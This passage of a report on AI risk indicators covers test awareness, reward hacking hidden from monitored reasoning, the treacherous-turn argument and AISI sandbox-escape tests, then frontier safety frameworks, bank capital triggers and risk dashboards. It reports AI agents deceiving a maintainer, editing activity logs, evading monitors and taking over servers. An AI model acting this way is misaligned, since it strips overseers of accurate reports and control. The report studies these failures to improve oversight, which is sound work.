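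A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In Anthropic's second incident, Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it had wrongly concluded that they were part of a test. AISI researchers later simulated their own incident to test whether such beliefs explained the model's behaviour there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

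Those findings make it risky to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a test. Testers also cannot correct their scores by a fixed factor, since suspecting a test made Fable 5.2 more careful and may have made Mythos 5 less careful.

### A training run that removed the visible signs

Training can also change an indicator. Many developers read models' written reasoning for signs of "reward hacking", which means getting a good score in an unintended way. They might be tempted to penalise a model whenever it describes a shortcut.

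*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant for the model's shortcuts was also accidentally applied to its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released.

| Measurement | Change during training |
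|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An engineer who watched only the model's words would have thought the problem was disappearing. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, then the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in vocabulary would therefore have overstated even the decline in mentioned shortcuts. These estimates are rough because the features are only a proxy for shortcuts.

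Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, and the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although Google compared only two runs. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training rewarded the model for mentioning shortcuts less, and some of the easiest ways to do that still involved taking them. The model therefore did not need a plan to keep taking shortcuts while mentioning them less. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, training on the indicator made it much less useful.

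### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario he called the "treacherous turn". In it, an AI system understands its own situation and has goals that its developers would not accept. While it is weak, revealing those goals would lead people to retrain it or shut it down, so it cooperates. People see its good record and give it more freedom. Once it is strong enough that nobody could stop it, it has no further reason to cooperate, and it acts on its real goals.

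The argument is against testing a system in a confined environment and releasing it if it behaves well. A friendly system would behave well there, but so would a hostile one that knew that good behavior would lead to its release. Because both are equally likely to behave well, good behavior cannot help testers tell them apart.

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a new model has an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of being clumsy and dangerous, and a 5% chance of being strategic and dangerous. A clumsy model passes each test half the time, while safe and strategic models always pass. The new model then passes five independent tests.

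| Type of model | Chance before the tests | Chance after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 93.6% |
| Clumsy and dangerous | 15% | 0.5% |
| Strategic and dangerous | 5% | 5.9% |

The tests were worth running because they cut the total chance of danger from 20% to about 6%. But they removed only the clumsy kind of danger. The strategic kind became slightly more likely, and further passes would not reduce its likelihood.

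A strategic AI system can deliberately make its test results look ordinary, which a volcano or refinery cannot do. A seismometer under Mount Ontake may have missed most of what mattered, but the volcano was not manipulating the readings. Improving a test of a strategic system may only help if the system does not know about the improvement or cannot control what the test measures. In the extreme case, which pessimists describe, no alarming result ever appears.

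To hide a goal during tests and act on it later, a model needs a goal that stays the same from one task to the next and is worth waiting for. It must also recognise tests reliably, because mistaking one for a real opportunity would expose it. And it must hide without slipping, which is hard when developers run hundreds of thousands of tests. A model that slipped on average once in 10,000 tests would almost certainly slip at least once in 100,000, although someone would still have to recognise the slip for what it was.

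Another objection, from the debate over warning shots, is that clumsier systems should fail first, so people would see botched attempts at deception. Bostrom's defenders can reply that training may remove the clumsy attempts and leave the skilled ones, or that people may see the failures but explain them away.

### How current models compare with the argument

Some of the abilities that a treacherous turn requires are growing. Developers often use one AI agent to monitor another. AISI tested this safeguard by asking models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the version with the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI did not identify did so in 32%.

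Those percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions. The test measured whether the model could do the task, not how likely it is to do it.

Written reasoning may also become less revealing. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this has less need to write down any plan it might have. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that they are being monitored.

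An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, offered a way around the problem. It tested whether models could work out their own situation and get past oversight. It argued that a model that fails such tests very likely cannot deceive its developers successfully in real use, whatever its intentions, and applied this argument to the Gemini models of the time. The reasoning is sound if the model is really trying, but it only works while models keep failing, and the AISI results suggest that they may not keep failing for much longer.

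Anthropic saw no sign in its six runs that a model was pursuing its own goals. The models were trying to finish the exercise they had been given, by exploiting weak passwords and using other basic techniques, and they left a full record of their reasoning. A model acting strategically would have had to recognise that it was on the real internet and hold back. Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on, while Mythos 5 argued itself out of that conclusion. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though a model that suspected it was being tested would also pass.

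Researchers draw different lessons from the same incidents. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026), quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who set up the tests, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, finds it significant that agents from several companies chose methods their operators had not authorised. He points out that the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this but have not managed to.

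Both readings can be right, because neither requires a hidden long-term goal. Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer to finish its task, and edited its activity when someone objected. Deception aimed at finishing a task is enough to make a model's behaviour look better than it is.

Not having seen a treacherous turn is weak evidence that none is coming, since under Bostrom's argument we would not expect to have seen one yet. But counting every good result as a sign of treachery would be a mistake, because then no evidence could reduce the worry. It is more useful to compare how models behave when they recognise a test with how they behave when they do not. Fable 5.2's fall from 34% to 7% shows a large gap on one task, but a model could acquire that gap simply by learning in training that obvious traps lead to penalties.

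The two explanations predict different records in ordinary use. A model that has only learned to avoid traps will still take shortcuts on tasks that don't resemble one, so developers who look should regularly find small and moderate incidents. A model that was waiting for an opportunity would avoid those incidents too. The 2026 record contains many such incidents, which fits the first explanation much better, at least for the models that caused them.

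## How capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks handle middling results

Developers who find small and moderate incidents still have to decide how capable a model can become before it needs stronger protection. They use frontier safety frameworks to try to settle this before they see test results. The decision is fairly easy when a model is clearly weak or clearly dangerous, but several important results in 2025 and 2026 fell in between.

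### From a capability to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the usual steps:

1. The company works out how a model could cause severe harm and defines the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It calls this a Critical Capability Level.
2. It tests a new frontier model before releasing it, giving the model the kinds of tools and extra computing power that outsiders might add.
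3. It sets an "alert threshold", meant to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
4. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and plan a response.
5. The response usually includes security against theft of the model's weights, and safeguards on its use, such as monitoring. For a model at a critical level, the company also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

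The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the margin for error. It has to cover how much models may improve before the next test and how much ability the current test may have missed:

margin = improvement per month × months between tests + ability the test may miss

When models improve quickly, the right alert threshold can be a score that looks ordinary. Suppose the critical level is 80 points on some scale, models gain 3 points a month, the company tests every six months, and a test may miss 10 points of ability. The alert threshold should then be 52, to allow for 18 points of progress between tests and the 10 points a test may miss. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the threshold should drop to 34.

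Companies don't know these quantities well. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold margin in the effective computing power used for training. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged on its page of policy updates (2026) that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It dropped the figure and extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Under the formula, longer intervals require a wider margin, though better tests reduce the margin needed.

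Google DeepMind's staff may also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it resembles how engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings.

### The three frameworks

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
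| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Levels | One threshold for most dangers, two for weapons | High and Critical | Critical, with a lower "tracked" level for some dangers |
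| Response | The company's own plan, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at Critical could open up unprecedented ones. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said that OpenAI would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment.

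Google DeepMind's tracked levels, added in April 2026, are the closest thing to an intermediate warning level. They cover significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level, and they call for a proportionate response. But the company may accept a model at the tracked level for misalignment if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That judgement relies on behavioural tests, which are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested.

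A company can set a capability threshold without being prepared to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve companies' policies.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. It required both filters that block dangerous answers and better protection of the model's weights.

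Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without establishing that the model needed them. In one trial described in the model's system card, people using the model averaged 63% on their plans to acquire a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Anthropic did not consider this proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models.

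A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out the danger is effectively lowering the threshold, because many amber readings then get the response meant for red. But a safeguard may not cover everything even after it is activated. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on some contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after the company first deployed them.

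Anthropic was still uncertain about biological risk in February 2026, when it announced version 3 of its policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended.

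Anthropic faced a similar problem that month with its threshold for AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all its frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to treat a middling result, since the obligation to investigate did not depend on deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

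OpenAI was unsure for less than a month whether its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

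The difference is partly because hacking ability is much easier to confirm. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore tried it on 20 more recent flaws, and the model found and used two that nobody had previously reported. In another test, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Researchers can safely watch an attack like that succeed on their own machines, but they can't safely have someone make and release a biological weapon. The middle band for biological weapons may last as long as the tests remain indirect.

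### What version 3 changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3 replaced this commitment with a plan for Anthropic and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

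For AI that can automate research, there is a large gap between what is recommended for developers and what Anthropic itself plans to do. The recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that even state-backed users or thieves could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development that other AI systems check, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and publish reports on the results.

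Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and American politics had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest of RAND's security levels was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

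Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months that weighs its models' abilities together with its safeguards. The report can describe a middling result in detail instead of reducing it to a yes or a no, as a threshold does. Anthropic must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company finished one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, in October 2026, almost three months early.

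Critics worried about losing a fixed point at which Anthropic would have to stop. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine in February 2026 that moving away from such thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Anthropic also still judges its own arguments in most cases, although it wrote in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment.

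It did retain a promise to delay highly capable models until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Several companies release comparable models within months of each other, so this condition will rarely be met. If they all reason this way, each can continue development because the others are continuing theirs.

Ambiguous test results are a weak reason for giving up the commitment to pause. Anthropic had already handled them by applying the safeguards anyway, and it reported that the burden had been reasonable. The stronger reason is that a single company might be unable to implement the next safeguards on its own. In that case, the old policy would have required a long, perhaps indefinite, pause. People who disagree about version 3 mostly disagree about whether such a pause would make the world safer.

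Anthropic had also relaxed its policy before. In 2024, it turned a threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities required ASL-3. In May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, explaining that the main danger was users getting around the filters rather than employees stealing the model. Both changes may have been correct, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company understands the risks better or has grown used to them.

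### A threshold met in advance

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers this threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that AI may largely explain and that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a doubled rate would give about 81-fold.

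Anthropic has had trouble defining its threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworded it three times between February and July 2026. Under the last revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate constant.

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible.

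METR based its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the private version of the report. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR found the public version understated the acceleration, since figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

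The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a separate METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline, which is progress without significant help from AI. But no one could tell from a range that wide whether the company was above or below 2.

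On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

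Acting on an expected crossing makes sense when the evidence arrives late. Benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. Like the margin in the formula, acting on an expected crossing starts the response earlier to make up for the time it takes to collect the evidence.

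The drawback is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. According to Zinner, METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. A company could use a private forecast to justify declaring a threshold either met or not met. Anthropic declared the threshold met when the observed figures were still arguable, which is some evidence that it did not use a forecast to avoid doing so.

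The declaration did not require a pause, and Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy does require an outside review of any risk report that covers models past this threshold and has important redactions.

METR had raised a more basic objection to Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it can fully automate it. A company could therefore underestimate the risk even if it is right that its models cannot replace its researchers.

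### Prompt Corrective Action

No AI framework has existed for long enough to show how well its thresholds work. American bank supervision is a better test, because it has used thresholds with mandatory responses since 1992. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors had let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called Prompt Corrective Action, which ties what supervisors must do to a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. These were the main cut-offs during the 2008 crisis:

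| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to 8% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Supervisors must impose tougher measures, such as requiring it to raise capital or find a buyer |
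| Critically undercapitalised | A separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Supervisors must usually close it within 90 days |

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the results of Prompt Corrective Action in June 2011. More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

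The triggers came late because capital is a lagging indicator. When borrowers get into trouble, a bank's earnings and the quality of its loans usually suffer before its reported capital does. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100 and debts of 98, so its capital is 2% of its assets. Closing it should cost the insurance fund nothing. But if its assets turn out to be worth only 80, the bank is 18 short, and the fund may have to cover much of that.

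The GAO also found that other indicators, including earnings and liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash), were important predictors of failure. Supervisors were free to act on these signs before capital fell but did not do so consistently. The GAO recommended that they consider additional triggers that would require earlier action.

The system may still have been useful. Most of the regulators and others the GAO interviewed thought it helped supervisors close banks in an orderly way and encouraged banks to raise capital. Banks that raised capital in time and survived would not appear among the failures, just as prevented disasters are missing from other records.

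In May 2008 an official at IndyMac's regulator let the California mortgage lender count $18 million it had just received as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept its reported capital ratio above the 10% cut-off for being "well capitalised". IndyMac failed in July, which cost the federal deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

Other banks looked sound without such help. Washington Mutual was still classed as well capitalised when it failed that September, after depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in ten days. Silicon Valley Bank also met the standard until shortly before its collapse in 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The banks' capital ratios were poor predictors of how quickly customers might withdraw their money.

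Unlike AI developers, bank supervisors have records of thousands of failures, agreed accounting rules for measuring capital, and the legal power to close a bank against its owners' wishes. If their capital-based triggers still came too late, we should expect AI thresholds to be late at times too, particularly where the company that wants to release the model also runs the tests.

### The case for thresholds and the case against

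A threshold lets a company decide what to do before it has a finished model, a launch date and competitors about to release their own. The savings and loan crisis is good evidence that people who are free to wait often wait too long. A threshold also gives employees and outsiders something definite to hold the company to. Anthropic says ASL-3 pushed it to build better filters, because the company had made them a condition of releasing its models. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the claim is plausible, because staff find it easier to get resources for work that a launch depends on.

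Any rule that requires action has to draw a line somewhere, which weakens the objection that strict thresholds treat small differences as large ones. Still, a bank with 9.9% capital is hardly riskier than one with 10.1%, and nobody can measure the acceleration of AI research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Developers should therefore treat a result close to the line as uncertain and publish the range along with the central estimate.

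Companies also have an incentive to score just below a cut-off. An AI company chooses its tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and can stop testing once a result is acceptable. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out these abilities, although it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated them was low. With hundreds of results, researchers could look for a suspicious cluster just below the cut-off, as economists do with incomes near a tax threshold. The leading AI companies have tested far too few models for that, so there is no good evidence on whether they steer results below cut-offs.

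The most serious objection to a single threshold is that it requires nothing of a company whose model is in the middle band. Extra levels help, and Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible for automated research. However, banks had five categories in 2008, and the triggers were still late because every category was based on capital, which is a lagging indicator. Adding levels to such an indicator gives only a little more warning.

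### What a lower threshold would fix

A lower threshold helps most when the indicator is sound and disasters follow middling readings either because those readings are common or because of regression in the tails. In the earlier model with a correlation of 0.5, lowering the alarm threshold from 3 standard deviations to 2 would catch half of the extreme outcomes instead of 12%. But the alarm would go off about 17 times as often, so the organisation needs a response it can repeat that often.

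It is much less useful when a disaster has many small causes, each with its own indicator. In the example with ten independent parts, setting an alarm on each part at 1.3, the typical level in a disaster, would trigger at least one alarm on roughly two days in three. A single threshold for the total of the ten readings would work far better.

If people ignore warnings, lowering the threshold helps only if crossing it requires a response. Otherwise it gives them more alarms to explain away. This was the reason for Prompt Corrective Action, and it also applies to OpenAI's staff on 27 June 2026, who saw an alert but were free to let the test continue.

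When calm encourages risk-taking, the threshold may be set on the wrong quantity. A bank regulator worried about long quiet periods needs a limit on borrowing, because market volatility during those periods would not reach even a lower alarm threshold. Similarly, an AI developer that gives a well-behaved model more permissions needs a limit on those permissions, whatever the model's alignment score.

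Lower thresholds also make it harder to learn from the record, because middling results then prompt responses that obscure the underlying risk, as alarming results already do.

No threshold can make up for an indicator that measures the wrong danger. BP could have halved the injury rate it was willing to accept at Texas City without learning how much liquid was in the tower. A lower threshold also can't detect a failure that doesn't appear in the test results. In a test of only 1,000 runs, even a rule to act after a single failure would usually miss break-ins as rare as those Anthropic found. Running the same test more often may not help if the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

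## What the mechanisms imply for dashboards and tripwires

An organisation that lowers a threshold will respond more often, so it needs to know when responding to a middling reading is worth the cost. The basic rule is to act when

chance of disaster × loss that acting would avert > cost of acting

In the worked example, stopping for a week removes that week's risk, so the rule gives a break-even point for each colour.

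| Rule | Weeks stopped | Disasters prevented | Stops for each extra disaster prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at red | 100 | 10 (27%) | 10 |
| Stop at amber too | 1,000 | 28 (76%) | 50 |
| Never run | 10,000 | 37 (100%) | 1,000 |

If a disaster is as bad as losing 30 weeks of work, the organisation should stop only at red. If it is as bad as losing 200 weeks, the organisation should stop at amber too. If it is worse than losing 1,000 weeks, the organisation should not run the system.

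The average number of stops per disaster prevented can mislead. If a manager thinks a disaster is as bad as 40 lost weeks, stopping only at red would lose 100 weeks and save the equivalent of 400, a net gain of 300. Stopping at amber too would cut that gain to 120, but the manager might still approve it because 1,000 stops would prevent 28 disasters, an average of about 36 stops each.

An amber reading can justify a response that costs less than stopping. If a disaster costs as much as 30 stops, stopping at amber is too expensive. An inspection that costs a tenth of a stop and averts 40% of disasters would still be worthwhile, because it saves an average of 0.24 stops in an amber week. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes a similar response at Google. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level,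 Google tested it more often and brought forward its safeguards.

For AI, people have to guess both the chance of disaster and the loss. A developer in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity" cannot say how likely a disaster is. Some people also think an AI catastrophe would be so bad that, under the rule, stopping would be justified even at green. The colours would then not help an organisation decide whether to stop, but it could still use them to decide which weeks to prioritise. If it could stop only 500 times, it should use 100 stops on the red weeks and 400 on amber ones, which would prevent about 18 disasters.

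A pause also has to lead to changes in the model or in how the developer releases it. Otherwise, it may only postpone the disaster.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) derives common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm. It models the routes by which harm could occur and the conditions under which a company releases a model. The inputs are still uncertain, but critics can challenge a stated estimate more easily than a phrase like "meaningful help".

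### False alarms

Most alarms in the worked example are false, even though the indicator is good. If the organisation stops only at red, it loses 100 weeks, and nothing would have gone wrong in 90 of them. If it also stops at amber, it loses 1,000 weeks, and nothing would have gone wrong in 972. The cost rule already counts these wasted weeks, but it assumes that people keep responding to alarms.

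Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who studies engineering risk at Stanford University, explains in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that people may switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, and that each false alarm can make them less likely to respond to the next. She recommends setting the threshold at a level where people will respond and still have enough time to do something useful.

Suppose the organisation uses the same alarm for amber and red weeks, and staff cannot tell them apart. If they respond to fewer than 36% of the alarms, they will prevent fewer than the ten disasters they could have prevented by responding only to red. Using different alarms reduces this danger, because staff who grow tired of amber warnings may still respond to red ones.

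People also need to know what to do when an alarm sounds. Paté-Cornell criticised the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US Department of Homeland Security then used, because it was unclear what an alert meant and how people should respond.

A threshold with few false alarms may give too little notice. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. At that speed, even a perfectly accurate alarm two hours before a break-in would not have prevented it. OpenAI could solve this by lowering the threshold to get earlier warnings or by responding faster, and responding faster would not add false alarms.

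### What AI risk dashboards leave out

Three dashboards show how people currently combine readings of AI risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a six-level scale that tracks seven signs of loss of control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, publishes an AI Dashboard with a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six test scores. The tests cover answers to dangerous biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), overconfidence, honesty under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in text-based games. When the dashboard launched, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6.

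Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform initially covered models from 15 developers and four dangers: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Its Risk Index combines a model's capabilities with its performance on safety tests.

None of these measures adjusts for how much people use AI. The loss-of-control scale, for example, distinguishes "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread" incidents, so the level could rise if people used AI agents ten times as much, even if each run stayed equally safe. That may suit a government concerned about total harm, but it would mislead a company checking whether its model had become more dangerous.

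Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public dashboard from an AI security company, comes closer because it reports failures per attempt or per run. In November 2026 it listed a 5.7% chance that one attempt would break Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries for an even chance of breaking Neon's safeguards and about 49 for Astra's. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they might need fewer. To estimate the total danger, we would also need to know how many people try.

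Concordia AI's headline figures show that the highest Risk Index reached by any model so far rose by 50% for loss of control and 38% for biological risk in the year before its first report. This record can never fall, and it tends to rise as the platform tests more models, even if the typical model is no more dangerous. It is still useful for models whose weights anyone can download, because the riskiest one remains available.

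In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Nobody has been able to calibrate the indices against disasters, so the danger may have risen by much more or much less than the indices did.

A dashboard should also show the uncertainty in individual test scores. A model that cheats in 8 of 100 independent runs could have a true cheating rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so if amber starts at 10%, the model might be green or amber. The Center for AI Safety announced its launch scores without margins of error, and the loss-of-control scale has no probabilities for its levels.

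### Adding up amber readings

When disasters come from many moderately raised factors, a dashboard needs a way to combine several amber readings. Suppose an organisation watches ten independent indicators, each amber in 9% of weeks and red in 1%. Four or more will be amber in only about one week in 110, which is slightly rarer than a red reading on a given indicator. A display of ten separate lights might not make it obvious how unusual that combination is.

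If the indicators share a cause, four amber readings at once are more common and may be the same fact counted four times. The loss-of-control scale has this weakness. It can move to level 3 when a system shows two or more signs, and to level 4 when three or more occur in a single case. A model that schemes will usually also deceive someone, so one act can count as two signs.

The scale also distinguishes controlled tests from real use, which makes the Hugging Face incident hard to place. The agents were in a test, which suggests level 1. But some falsified records, many cooperated to get around their restrictions, and together they took over servers and harmed another company, which fits level 4. A better rule would classify incidents by where the effects occurred rather than where the run began.

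Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide a single extreme reading. A model that scores 30 on all six of the Center for AI Safety's tests has a Risk Index of 30. A model that scores 10 on five tests and 100 on the sixth has an index of 25, so it ranks as safer even if the sixth test measures help with dangerous biology. A dashboard should show the worst score alongside the average, because the worst score is better at revealing a disaster with a single large cause. The average is still better for disasters with many small causes.

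A safety score should also count mistakes in both directions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. If it measured only refusals of harmful requests, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Dashboards could likewise show how many of their past amber and red ratings were not followed by an incident.

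### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A tripwire leaves less to judgement than a dashboard, but only if its designers chose the right events. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assesses ten incidents against eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response.

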